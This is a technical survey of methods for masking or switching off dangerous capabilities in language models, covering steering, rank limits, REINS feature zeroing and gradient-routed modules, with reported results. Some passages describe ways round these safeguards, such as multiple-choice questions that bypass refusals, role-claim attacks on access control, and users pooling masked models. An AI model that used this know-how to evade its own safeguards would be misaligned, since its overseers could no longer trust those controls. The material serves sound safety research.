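The columns of V are a few orthonormal directions, four in the experiments. The edit replaces the hidden state's components along these directions, Vᵀh, with Ah + b, where V, A and b are all learned. If A and b are zero, the edit is the projection h' = (I − VVᵀ)h, which removes these components. If only A is zero, every state gets the same components, b. If A equals Vᵀ and b is zero, the edit changes nothing. Whether such an edit is a suppression mask therefore depends on what it has learned, particularly whether Ah reintroduces the information that the edit subtracts.

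### Willingness and knowledge

Refusal training and most safety steering change whether a model refuses to explain something dangerous, such as how to culture a pathogen. A capability mask is supposed to make the model unable to explain it, by acting on the knowledge itself.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares how models respond to hazardous WMDP questions in open form and as multiple choice. Models that refused a question in open form almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and they answered it correctly about as often as questions they never refused. Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of what a model knows. Multiple-choice accuracy, which Vanagas and colleagues use to score their rank limits, is a better one, although choosing an option is easier than working out a protocol.

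A model's willingness to answer also has internal structure. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that, at the end of an instruction, hidden states cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while at the formatting tokens that follow, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge, and concluded that in both cases the model makes a general commitment to decline and then specifies the type of refusal. This complicates testing, because a model with its virology knowledge masked may well decline because it lacks the knowledge, and a count of refusals would not distinguish this from a safety refusal. Refusal depends on comparatively few directions in the hidden states, so it is easily disrupted by anyone who can edit them.

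Steering a model's willingness to answer can also damage its knowledge. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused one request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped one of these features, at the sixth layer, to 10 or 12. At 10, refusals of unsafe prompts in the Wild Guard test set rose from 58% to 91%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 41%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 68.8% to 58.6%. At 12, MMLU accuracy fell to 36.0%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.5% to 35.6%. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so the losses came from worse answers. The steering did not target knowledge of dangerous subjects, as a mask would, and a mask with this much collateral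 loss would be unusable.

### Steering each user towards a permitted region

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply steering directly to access control. They consider a company where staff from human resources, finance, legal, sales and research share one model, which should answer the same question differently for each department. They noticed that the model's hidden states for the same question form separate clusters under different permissions, most clearly in the middle layers.

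Before deployment, the system averages the states for each permission at a few selected layers. These averages serve as anchors. When a question arrives, the system measures how far its states lie from the anchor of the user's own department and combines the distances into a risk score. Below a lower threshold the model answers normally. Above an upper threshold it refuses. In between, the system steers the state:

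h' = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ_j (c_j − h)

Here c_p is the anchor for the user's permission, and the sum runs over the anchors c_j of the permissions that the user lacks. The first added term pulls the state towards the permitted region, and the second pushes it away from the others. With the chosen values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, and four forbidden departments, the formula simplifies to

h' = 0.48h + 0.6c_p − 0.02 Σ_j c_j

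The steered state keeps 48% of the original hidden state in every direction and adds a constant that depends only on the user. This shrinks the differences between questions but doesn't remove any of them, so the method is steering toward a per-user target, not a suppression mask.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and a synthetic set of 11,000 questions. The violation rate, which reflects how often restricted terms appear in answers, was between 0.005 and 0.009, compared with 0.018 to 0.033 when the access rules were written into the system prompt instead. Attackers who claimed another role succeeded in 8% to 10% of attempts, compared with 28% to 31% against the written rules. Answering took 10% to 25% longer than with the unmodified model. The share of permitted answers that satisfied the user's request was practically unchanged for Qwen3-8B but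 fell from 0.81 to 0.75 for Gemma-7B.

It is less clear that the steering formula reduces violations. When Zhang and colleagues varied α, the violation rate was 0.013 at both 0 and their chosen value of 0.6. When they varied β, it was 0.020 at both 0 and their chosen value of 0.02. Much of the reduction may come from the upper threshold, which makes the system refuse risky questions. They also compared the system only with prompts, not with filters or separate modules for each department. They assumed query access and secure logins throughout, and measured whether answers stay in scope, not whether the model has lost an ability.

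### Inhibiting harmful features and strengthening refusal

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a mask with steering. The system works on sparse features at every layer of Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as a money-laundering question from someone who claims to run a crowdfunding campaign for a film.

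For each request, REINS first lets the model begin its answer without intervention. It then estimates how much each feature supported that opening and selects the strongest contributors. In a second run, it sets these features to zero at every token of the answer. It also raises a fixed set of refusal features during the first few tokens. For that set, Ding and colleagues chose features that are more active in written refusals than in neutral or harmful answers. An optional gate applies the whole intervention only when the prompt's features resemble those of known harmful prompts.

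The table gives the results in percent. A collapsed answer is degenerate text, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column measures unintended changes to the model's output. "Refusal feature only" is O'Brien and colleagues' method, adapted to this model.

| System | Harmful answers | Refusals | Collapsed answers | MMLU-Pro | Unintended changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
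| Refusal feature only | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 6.2 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 0.1 |

The 90.3% starting point is high partly because Ding and colleagues revised the set's prompts until this same model tended to comply. On three outside test sets, the unmodified model gave harmful answers about half the time, and REINS still did better than the other steering methods.

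When REINS only zeroed harmful features, it gave fewer harmful answers but often produced harmless text instead of a refusal. Strengthening refusal alone produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. Zeroing fits the definition of a suppression mask, although REINS selects features separately for each prompt and is designed to stop one answer, not to make a subject unavailable. For the money-laundering request, the zeroed features included ones for sourcing drugs and looking up private addresses. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the features capture harmful assistance in general, but it could equally mean that the method also selects irrelevant features. They did not test whether the model could still recall the underlying facts.

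### Whether suppression is steering in reverse

If suppression were just steering with a negative α, a vector that reliably induces a behaviour would also reliably remove it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both directions for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 equals the distance between the model's average states without and with the behaviour. They then asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. A score of 0 means that steering did not change the model's answer, and 1 means that it moved the answer as far as a transcript with the behaviour would have.

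On real conversations, one vector for high stakes scored 0.72 at a strength of 1 and 1.34 at 2, but about −0.07 at every negative strength. For deception in role-play, a vector of the same kind scored 0.35 at a strength of 2 and 0.12 at −2, so steering in either direction made the model more likely to report deception. One sycophancy vector had roughly equal and opposite effects at positive and negative strengths. Even the positive results were mostly limited to the model's yes-or-no judgements, and its own writing changed little in most of the tests.

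Bajwa and Poesio steered only transcripts that already lacked the behaviour, so these figures are not evidence that negative steering fails to suppress it. They acknowledge this and call for a separate evaluation that starts from cases where the model shows the behaviour.

Wu, Yu and colleagues ran this kind of test for concepts. They trained vectors that make Gemma models bring a concept into their answers, such as terms related to apple trees, and then reversed the sign on prompts written to elicit the concept. The reversed vectors suppressed it without further training, but less well than a written instruction to avoid it. On Gemma-3-27B, their best vector scored 1.03 out of 2 and the instruction scored 1.26. The vector resisted attacks better than written instructions in a separate test with 20 rules about the form of an answer. When users told the model to ignore its instructions, the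 vector scored 0.73 and written instructions scored 0.28 or less.

The prompts in the main test called for the concept, so the hidden states presumably had large components along v, in which case subtraction and projection have similar effects. Even so, how well a vector induced concepts did not predict how well it suppressed them. At one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the vector from the new training method was better at inducing concepts than one from standard training (0.89 against 0.79) but slightly worse at suppressing them (1.10 against 1.15). The suppression score also depends only on what the model writes, so a model that avoids mentioning apple trees may still retain knowledge of how to graft them.

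## Switching capabilities off in a trained model by limiting rank

Rank limiting constrains the weight matrices that compute a model's hidden states, so that each matrix's output can vary in fewer independent directions. Steering and projection instead edit the hidden states after the model has computed them.

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each made of a row a and a column b. A piece takes the dot product of the input and a, then multiplies b by the result. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two pieces. The first has a₁ = (1, 1) and b₁ = (2, 2), and the second has a₂ = (1, −1) and b₂ = (1, −1). For the input (1, 0), the first piece outputs (2, 2) and the second outputs (1, −1), which add up to (3, 1). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of pieces that add up to it, which is two for this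 matrix.

Without the second piece, the matrix has rank 1, and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce (2, 2) instead of (3, 1) and (1, 3). This output can no longer be used by later layers to distinguish the two inputs, although the difference may still reach them through what other layers have added to the hidden state. Because b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, dropping the second piece has the same effect as multiplying the matrix by a projection that removes the b₂ direction from its output. If they were not perpendicular, the first piece would still produce some output along b₂.

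### Nested Least-Privilege Networks

Rauba and colleagues presented their method, Nested Least-Privilege Networks, at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It is named after the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that grants each user only the access a task requires. Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) introduced the underlying construction in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* as a way to save computation.

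The first step replaces a weight matrix W with two factors, W ≈ BA. Row i of A and column i of B make up piece i. At setting g, the model uses only the first g pieces:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

The other pieces stay in storage, and the operator restores them by raising g. The matrix's input and output lists keep the same lengths at every setting, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

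At setting g, every output is a mixture of the columns b₁ to b_g. Setting g + 1 allows the same mixtures plus any amount of the next column, so the outputs available at a lower setting are a subset of those available at a higher one. This is why the networks are called nested. Rauba and colleagues define a user's privilege as the set of computations that the model can reach in this sense. A higher setting does not guarantee better answers, because the model's weights are fixed and it adds the next column's contribution whether or not it helps with the question.

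The second step chooses starting values for A and B by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them from largest to smallest. The first g pieces add up to the closest rank-g approximation of the original matrix, so the model keeps most of what it learned before the replacement.

Sorting the pieces is not enough, because ordinary training makes a model rely on all of them at once. When Rauba and colleagues dropped pieces from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B without further training, perplexity rose drastically well before the rank was low. The third step therefore trains A and B to work at both full and reduced rank. Each update runs the same text at full rank and at a random lower rank, then adjusts A and B to reduce both prediction losses. The first piece is used in almost every run and the last only in runs at full rank, so training tends to put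 the most widely useful information into the early pieces. Rauba and van der Schaar found this order in an adapted language model. In one matrix of its first block, the length of the vector a fell from 3.1 for the first piece to 1.4 for the last of 1,024. The rows and columns of ordinary weight matrices showed no such order.

Low ranks produce larger losses, which could dominate the training. For each rank, the training therefore minimises

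e⁻ˢL + s

where L is the prediction loss and s is a number learned for that rank. For a given L, the minimum lies where e⁻ˢ = 1/L, so a rank with twice the loss gets half the weight.

Training at a second, varying rank as well as at full rank makes a model much more accurate at lower ranks. Rauba and van der Schaar trained a small image classifier at full rank only, and it scored 87% at full rank but averaged 48% at lower ranks. When they added the second rank, the scores were 88% and 79%. This is useful for saving computation, but the training makes the lower ranks as capable as possible and does nothing to remove a dangerous subject. A mask therefore depends on finding rank limits that happen to hurt that subject more than others.

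### Accuracy against rank and difficulty

Rauba and colleagues first tested the method on three tasks whose difficulty they could control. The models had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, whether one string was longer than another, and whether one string contained another. The table shows accuracy in percent at full rank and at one sixteenth of full rank, averaged over all difficulty levels.

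| Model | Brackets | Length comparison | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99 → 92 | 99 → 71 | 100 → 78 |
| Pythia-1B | 99 → 87 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 → 98 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 97 |

On Pythia-1B, accuracy on easy bracket strings stayed near its maximum at moderate ranks but fell much further on deeply nested ones. A single rank limit for the whole model might therefore weaken performance on hazardous tasks such as planning an experiment with a pathogen, which are presumably harder than most everyday requests, but it would also weaken legitimate difficult work in every subject. Llama-3.2-1B lost at most four points on any task, so a low rank does not guarantee low ability. Rauba and colleagues describe rank as a proxy for capability and do not assume that any given rank corresponds to a particular skill.

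Some rules start each question at the lowest rank and raise it step by step while the model's confidence in its answer remains low. On Pythia-1B's substring task, this approach reached 89% accuracy with an average rank of 291, while choosing one fixed rank in advance gave 92% with an average of 597. Such a rule grants less privilege on easy questions, but access control would also need a maximum rank for each user. This is because a mask on virology should lower the model's confidence on virology questions, and the rule would respond by raising the rank.

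### Suppressing chemistry and biology in Qwen2.5-0.5B

To suppress subjects selectively, Rauba and colleagues replaced the matrices in the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with factors, which they trained on about a billion tokens of general text. Each of these layers has three matrices. The gate and up matrices read the hidden state, and the down matrix writes the layer's result back to it. They lowered the rank of one matrix at a time and measured accuracy on the biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics questions in MMLU.

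Most of these limits had no statistically detectable effect on any subject, while a few clearly lowered accuracy in particular subjects. Limits on down matrices had the largest and most persistent effects, perhaps because these matrices write directly to the hidden state. The strongest effects tended to be in the earlier blocks in Qwen, but were spread over more of the model in Llama-3.2-1B. Very low ranks affected more subjects in more places, so they were less selective.

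The next step used beam search to combine several limits into one mask. A limit qualified if it lowered scores on the target subjects by at least one percentage point on average and on the other subjects by no more than one. From these, the search took the 20 best matrices, with up to two ranks for each. At every stage it kept the eight best combinations and extended each by one matrix, up to nine times, before adjusting the ranks.

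Rauba and colleagues found combinations that lowered accuracy in chemistry, and others that lowered it in both chemistry and biology, and report no degradation elsewhere. Many different combinations worked, just as Bayazit and colleagues found very different weight masks for the same facts. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that limiting one layer may not remove a capability that the model computes in several places. They do not describe testing the combinations they found on questions that the search had not used, so the reported selectivity may partly be due to chance.

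### A separate setting for each user

Vanagas, who had also worked on the earlier paper, ran that test with colleagues on a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, using the same mechanism. The model has 28 blocks with three MLP matrices each, so there are 84 matrices to limit. With ten levels for each matrix, there are 10⁸⁴ possible settings.

The researchers changed the training to suit such masks. Half of the random draws lower every matrix to the same level, as before. The other half lower only one to three matrices, each to its own level, because a user's mask will normally limit only a few. This training took 23 hours on one graphics processor, and the operator does it only once. Each new user then needs only a new search, or can reuse the setting of someone with the same permissions.

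The search first limits the rank of one matrix at a time, at several levels, then combines promising limits by beam search. To choose candidates, Vanagas and colleagues also estimated the effect of every possible limit from a single run of the model and its gradients. In a check on 24 limits, the estimate had the right sign in 92% of cases but understated large effects. Using it did not change the chemistry mask the search finally selected. A search that started from randomly chosen matrices achieved 71% as much suppression and took 2.8 times as many evaluations. Even a search restricted to the matrices that looked least specific to chemistry lowered chemistry accuracy by 7.4 points, so finding some way to reduce it was not difficult.

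For a mask aimed at one subject, the score of a candidate setting is

score = retained accuracy − 2·max(target accuracy, 0.25) − 100·(excess loss) − fluency cost

The excess loss is the part of any drop beyond one percentage point in a group of retained subjects. A two-point drop in one group therefore gives a penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1. Lowering biology from 68% to 25% would gain only 2 × 0.43 = 0.86, so suppressing biology cannot offset serious damage to retained subjects. The fluency cost is an estimate of how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. Separately, a mask may not raise perplexity by more than 10%.

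The max in the formula stops the reward from increasing once accuracy falls to 25%, the level of guessing, because a lower score is a sign that the model still has the knowledge. If the model scored 15%, a user could rule out its choice and guess among the other three options, and would be right (1 − 0.15)/3 ≈ 28% of the time. If the model never chose the correct answer but varied its wrong ones, the user could ask repeatedly until only the correct option remained. Without the max, a setting that reverses the model's answers would earn a higher reward than one that reduces its knowledge.

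### Results on questions the search had not used

Vanagas and colleagues split every set of questions in two before measuring anything. They searched for masks using one half and scored the finished masks once on the held-out half. During the search, they resampled that first half's questions 1,000 times for each candidate and judged it by its lower-quartile score instead of its best, to guard against choosing masks that scored well by luck.

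The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, first on the search half and then on the held-out half. A negative number means accuracy rose. The last column shows the rise in perplexity.

| Mask | Target subject | Nearby subjects | Distant subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 → 3.8 | −2.9 → 1.7 | 0.4 → 2.9 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 → 5.3 | −1.7 → 2.3 | 0.2 → 2.9 | 10% |
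| Cybersecurity | 3.4 → −1.0 | −2.3 → 0.6 | −0.4 → −1.9 | 12% |

Suppression of biology was half as strong on the held-out half of the questions as on the search half, and suppression of chemistry was a third as strong. The cybersecurity mask suppressed nothing. All three masks seemed to improve scores in nearby subjects such as college biology on the search half, but lowered them on the held-out half. The biology mask lowered scores in distant subjects such as philosophy and international law by 2.9 points, not much less than the 3.8-point drop in biology.

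These masks were also far from their goal of 25%. The relevant mask lowered the model's accuracy on held-out questions from 65.1% to 61.3% in biology and from 47.8% to 42.5% in chemistry. The chemistry test had about 204 questions, so the 5.3-point fall represents roughly 11 more wrong answers. The masks also did not clearly separate the hazardous subjects from one another. The biology mask lowered held-out chemistry accuracy by 4.5 points, and the cybersecurity mask lowered biology accuracy by as much as the biology mask did. Both studies used linear probes to check whether rank limits remove information or only hide it, and both concluded that they mostly remove it, but these masks removed only a small part of the capability.

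The gap between the two halves is expected, because the mask was chosen by search. A mask's measured effect is its real effect plus some chance variation from the particular questions used. Searching thousands of settings favours masks that benefited from chance, and that benefit does not recur on new questions. The measured results overstate suppression and understate collateral loss, because both errors raise the score. A developer who tests a mask only on the data used to choose it will therefore think it both stronger and safer than it is. The held-out half stays reliable only while nobody uses it to choose between masks.

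Cybersecurity was difficult to suppress even on the search half. No setting kept the rise in perplexity within the 10% limit, and the best available one raised perplexity by 12%. Part of the reason is that the unmasked model answered fewer cybersecurity questions correctly, which left fewer correct answers for a mask to remove. Vanagas and colleagues repeated the comparison with 87 questions per subject that the unmasked model had answered correctly. Limits on single matrices then disturbed cybersecurity about as much as biology, while chemistry was still easier to disturb than either. They leave open whether the relevant knowledge is widely distributed or lies partly in the attention layers, which their method does not limit.

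A second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gave similarly mixed results. The biology mask lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on the search half of the questions and by 6.1 on the held-out half. The chemistry mask lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the search half but raised it by 4.1 on the held-out half. Only the biology result was statistically distinguishable from no suppression.

### Combining two masks

Some users should have access to neither biology nor chemistry. The obvious way to combine the two masks is to set each matrix to the lower of its two levels, which allows no output that either mask blocks. For example, if the biology mask sets three matrices to levels 4, 10 and 7, and the chemistry mask sets them to 10, 5 and 6, the combined mask sets them to 4, 5 and 6.

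Vanagas and colleagues prove that the combined mask suppresses each subject at least as well as that subject's separate mask, assuming that lowering a level never improves accuracy. They also show that this assumption sometimes fails, since accuracy rose by up to 4.3 points in 383 of 2,016 measurements with a single limited matrix. Removing a piece can improve accuracy if that piece was interfering with the answer.

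Combined masks nevertheless held up fairly well. The researchers built pairs and triples from 13 masks and compared each combination with its separate masks, in 180 comparisons. On the held-out half, the combination suppressed a subject less than the separate mask in only 35 comparisons, never by more than 2.4 points and never by a statistically significant amount. On average, combining masks deepened suppression by 2.8 points for biology and chemistry and 1.8 for cybersecurity. In this sense, security approximately composes. The evidence from SmolLM2 is weaker, since 17 of 36 combinations suppressed less than the separate mask. The only significant effect in that model was a further fall of 6.9 points in biology when all three masks applied.

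On the search half, combining masks had appeared to weaken suppression, with 102 of the 180 combinations suppressing less than the separate masks. The chemistry mask lowered the chemistry score by 16.0 points alone, but by only 9.2 when combined with the biology mask. On the held-out half, the figures were 5.3 and 6.9, so the combination was slightly stronger. Combining had looked harmful on the search half because the search had selected the separate mask for its good result on those questions but had not selected the combination.

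Protection is harder to guarantee when users pool their answers. Suppose two users are both barred from biology, but their masks limit different matrices. To guarantee that they learn no biology together, the operator would have to test the model with every matrix set to the higher of the two users' levels, which in this example is the full model. One remedy is to give everyone barred from biology the same biology limits, whatever else their masks contain. The higher of two users' levels then never exceeds those limits.

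Combining masks preserves useful abilities less reliably. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when its margin, the right option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options, is positive. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and each of two masks reduces it by 0.6. Either mask alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the answer is still correct, but both together leave −0.2, so the answer is wrong. If every retained question were like this, neither mask alone would cause any collateral loss, but together they would destroy all the retained accuracy. The losses of the separate masks are therefore not enough to put a limit on the combined loss. On the target subject, the same effect helps the operator, who wants the model to answer wrongly.

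Vanagas and colleagues observed this on real questions. Of 92 questions on nearby subjects that the model answered correctly with each of the biology and chemistry masks alone, it got three wrong with both together. The damage was much greater in SmolLM2, where no single mask changed accuracy on distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

Combining masks also reduced fluency. In Qwen3-1.7B, combining the biology and chemistry masks raised perplexity by 18%, and adding the cybersecurity mask raised it by 37%. No combination of separately chosen masks met the 10% limit in either model, but Vanagas and colleagues found settings within the limit when they searched directly for a mask that suppressed several subjects. A provider with five restricted subjects would have 26 combinations of two or more to test, and some would probably need a search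 of their own.

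## Training a capability into a part that can be switched off

A mask added after training has to work with the way training arranged the model's knowledge. Ordinary training adjusts nearly every weight on nearly every passage, so texts on virology and cooking change the same matrices, and nothing keeps virology separate from other subjects. This may be why Vanagas and colleagues' biology mask also damaged distant subjects. The alternative is to decide before training which part of the model will learn a subject, so that the operator can switch that part off later.

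### Gradient routing

For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to control which weights learn from which text. They multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. For the output a of a layer, the rule is

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

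where stop(a) has the same value as a but sends no gradient back. Whatever m is, x equals a, so the mask does not affect the prediction. With m = 1, the weights that compute a learn from the text, and with m = 0 they do not.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California". Wherever it was the next word, only the first entry of the hidden state passed gradients back in the middle layers. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the researchers had not routed. They call this absorption. They propose that routing a few labelled texts creates a feature in the chosen region, which then also helps to predict related texts. The model makes smaller errors on those texts, so the rest of it has less to learn from them.

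A harder test used a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially harmed general ability more. After 32 training steps on web text to repair the damage and a little retraining on virology, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The routing had concentrated some virology in the chosen neurons, but the model also relied on them for other text.

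Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by switching the dedicated part off whenever the model trains on text labelled as ordinary, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. They used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. They removed one subject permanently, whereas access control needs several parts that an operator can switch separately.

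### How the modules work

Roland and colleagues published such a method in July 2026, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). In each transformer block, GRAM keeps the MLP layer as the core and places several small MLPs beside it, one for each restricted subject. If E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules, the layer's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

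Each m is 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. The block adds h_out to the hidden state.

Suppose that for some token the core outputs (2, 1) and the virology module outputs (0.5, −1). With the module on, the layer adds (2.5, 0) to the hidden state, and with the module off it adds (2, 1). Setting m to 0 removes only the module's output and leaves the core's output at that layer unchanged, even where the two overlap. A projection would delete everything along a chosen direction, including the core's contribution. Later layers receive a different hidden state when the module is off, so their outputs change too. Zeroing the module cannot remove what the core has learned about viruses, so the mask's effectiveness depends on how well training confined that knowledge to the module.

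To achieve that separation, the training treats two kinds of batch differently. A core batch, which contains general text, always runs and updates the core parameters (including the attention layers, the token table and the core MLPs). With a probability called core robustness, the training also switches on and updates one randomly chosen module on a core batch. Without this step, the modules would never run on general text during training, and switching on the virology module for a vaccine researcher could disturb the model's answers on other subjects.

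An auxiliary batch contains text from one restricted subject, such as virology papers. The core and the virology module both run on it. The module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it only with a probability called auxiliary spread. The third hyperparameter, the auxiliary factor, sets how often each subject's text appears in training.

In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues set core robustness to 0.2 and auxiliary spread to 0.5. Every batch of virology papers updates the module, and about half also update the core. The module is running during these core updates, so if it already predicts the specialised parts well, the remaining errors mostly concern things like scientific English, which the core may safely learn.

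### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues express ability on a subject as an amount of training. They first train a baseline, an ordinary transformer that learns from all the data, and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. To each record they fit a curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers. They then use the curve to look up the step at which the baseline had the same loss as the model under test. The compute ratio is that step divided by the baseline's final step. If the baseline trained for 100,000 steps and had the masked model's virology loss after 60,000, the masked model's ratio is 0.6.

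Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 on general text and permitted subjects, and 0 on masked ones. No practical method reaches 0, because a model that knows English can predict much of a virology paper without knowing any virology. The realistic standard is to filter the training data and train a separate model for each set of permissions.

Most of the fall in loss comes early in training, so a large difference in steps can correspond to a small difference in loss. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model has 60% of the capability. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were 0, its loss would be only 5% above the baseline's.

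### Children's stories

The first tests used 26-million-parameter models and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, each had its own module. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, with an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, and with low-rank adapters. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W. The researchers trained a model on core text only, froze it, and trained one adapter for each topic on a mixture of that topic and core text.

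The table gives average compute ratios for core text, for topics that were switched on (retain) and for topics that were switched off (forget).

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

GRAM closely matched filtering with one training run instead of five. The adapters suppressed the forbidden topics more strongly but lost more general ability. The stories also show a module's effect. One opening has a boy named Samuel wake to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with Samuel finding a small, glowing alien, whereas with the module off, he saw tiny robots working in the fields.

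Raising the auxiliary spread hyperparameter from 0 to 1 increased the retain ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 but also increased the forget ratio from 0.69 to 0.89, so improving one worsens the other. With the core robustness hyperparameter at 0, the core ratio was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on. Both were about 0.93 at core robustness settings between 0.4 and 0.8. At 1, the core ratio with every module off fell to 0.79, because the core had never run alone in training.

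Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text fixed. The core ratio stayed near 0.88 and the retain ratio near 0.9. The forget ratio rose modestly but remained below 0.75.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Topics in children's stories are harmless and easy to tell apart, so the main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and real text. The core data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and general scientific papers. Each of four restricted subjects had about 40 million tokens: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The scientific papers in the core data were processed in the same way as the restricted ones, so that learning how papers are formatted would not be mistaken for learning a restricted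 subject. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP and had 49 million parameters across all layers.

GRAM and the adapters nearly matched data filtering on core text, permitted subjects and masked subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. To match filtering on permitted subjects, GRAM's training sampled the restricted text at three or four times its natural share of the data. Unlearning did worse than either method, and fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

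A module can be partly on. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised the virology module's multiplier from 0 to 1, the virology ratio climbed steadily to about 0.98 while the core ratio stayed at about 1. They also measured the loss on each token in a few sentences, which they had picked as illustrations. With the virology module off, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but barely changed on grammatical words.

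With four modules, an operator can offer 2⁴ = 16 combinations of permissions. The model's ability in virology was the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, even though no batch in this experiment had trained more than one module. The adapters did worse in every category when all four were active. Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for this difference. The difference matters because a defence laboratory might well need both nuclear physics and cybersecurity.

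### When half the labels are missing

All these results depend on knowing which texts belong to which subject. Nobody can label an entire pretraining corpus reliably, and the core will learn virology from a virology paper that is mistaken for general text. Roland and colleagues therefore trained models with 400 million parameters on data with half the labels removed. For filtering and the adapters, they had to treat unlabelled text as core text. For GRAM, they switched on and updated the core and every module on each unlabelled batch.

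With all four subjects masked, GRAM had a forget ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Its core ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The lower forget ratio is probably due to absorption. The labelled papers make the virology module the part of the model that best predicts virology text, so unlabelled virology papers mostly strengthen that module instead of the core.

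In earlier work, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish mislabelled, and tried to remove the Spanish. Their method removed more Spanish than filtering did at every non-zero rate of mislabelling they tried, but it also harmed the English more. In models from 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as size increased.

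This is GRAM's most important advantage over filtering, but the experiment measured only the model with every module off, which is half of what access control requires. The researchers had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size to get good results. Unlabelled batches train all the modules together, so one module might learn another's subject. Switching on the cybersecurity module could then unlock some virology as well.

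### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. They looked only at models with virology permitted and the other three subjects masked. For filtering, GRAM and adapters, the forget ratio fell as the models grew, while ability on core text held up. The researchers suggest that a small baseline improves on a restricted subject mainly by learning general English, which a masked model learns too. They think more of a large baseline's improvement comes from learning the subject itself, which the masked model doesn't do.

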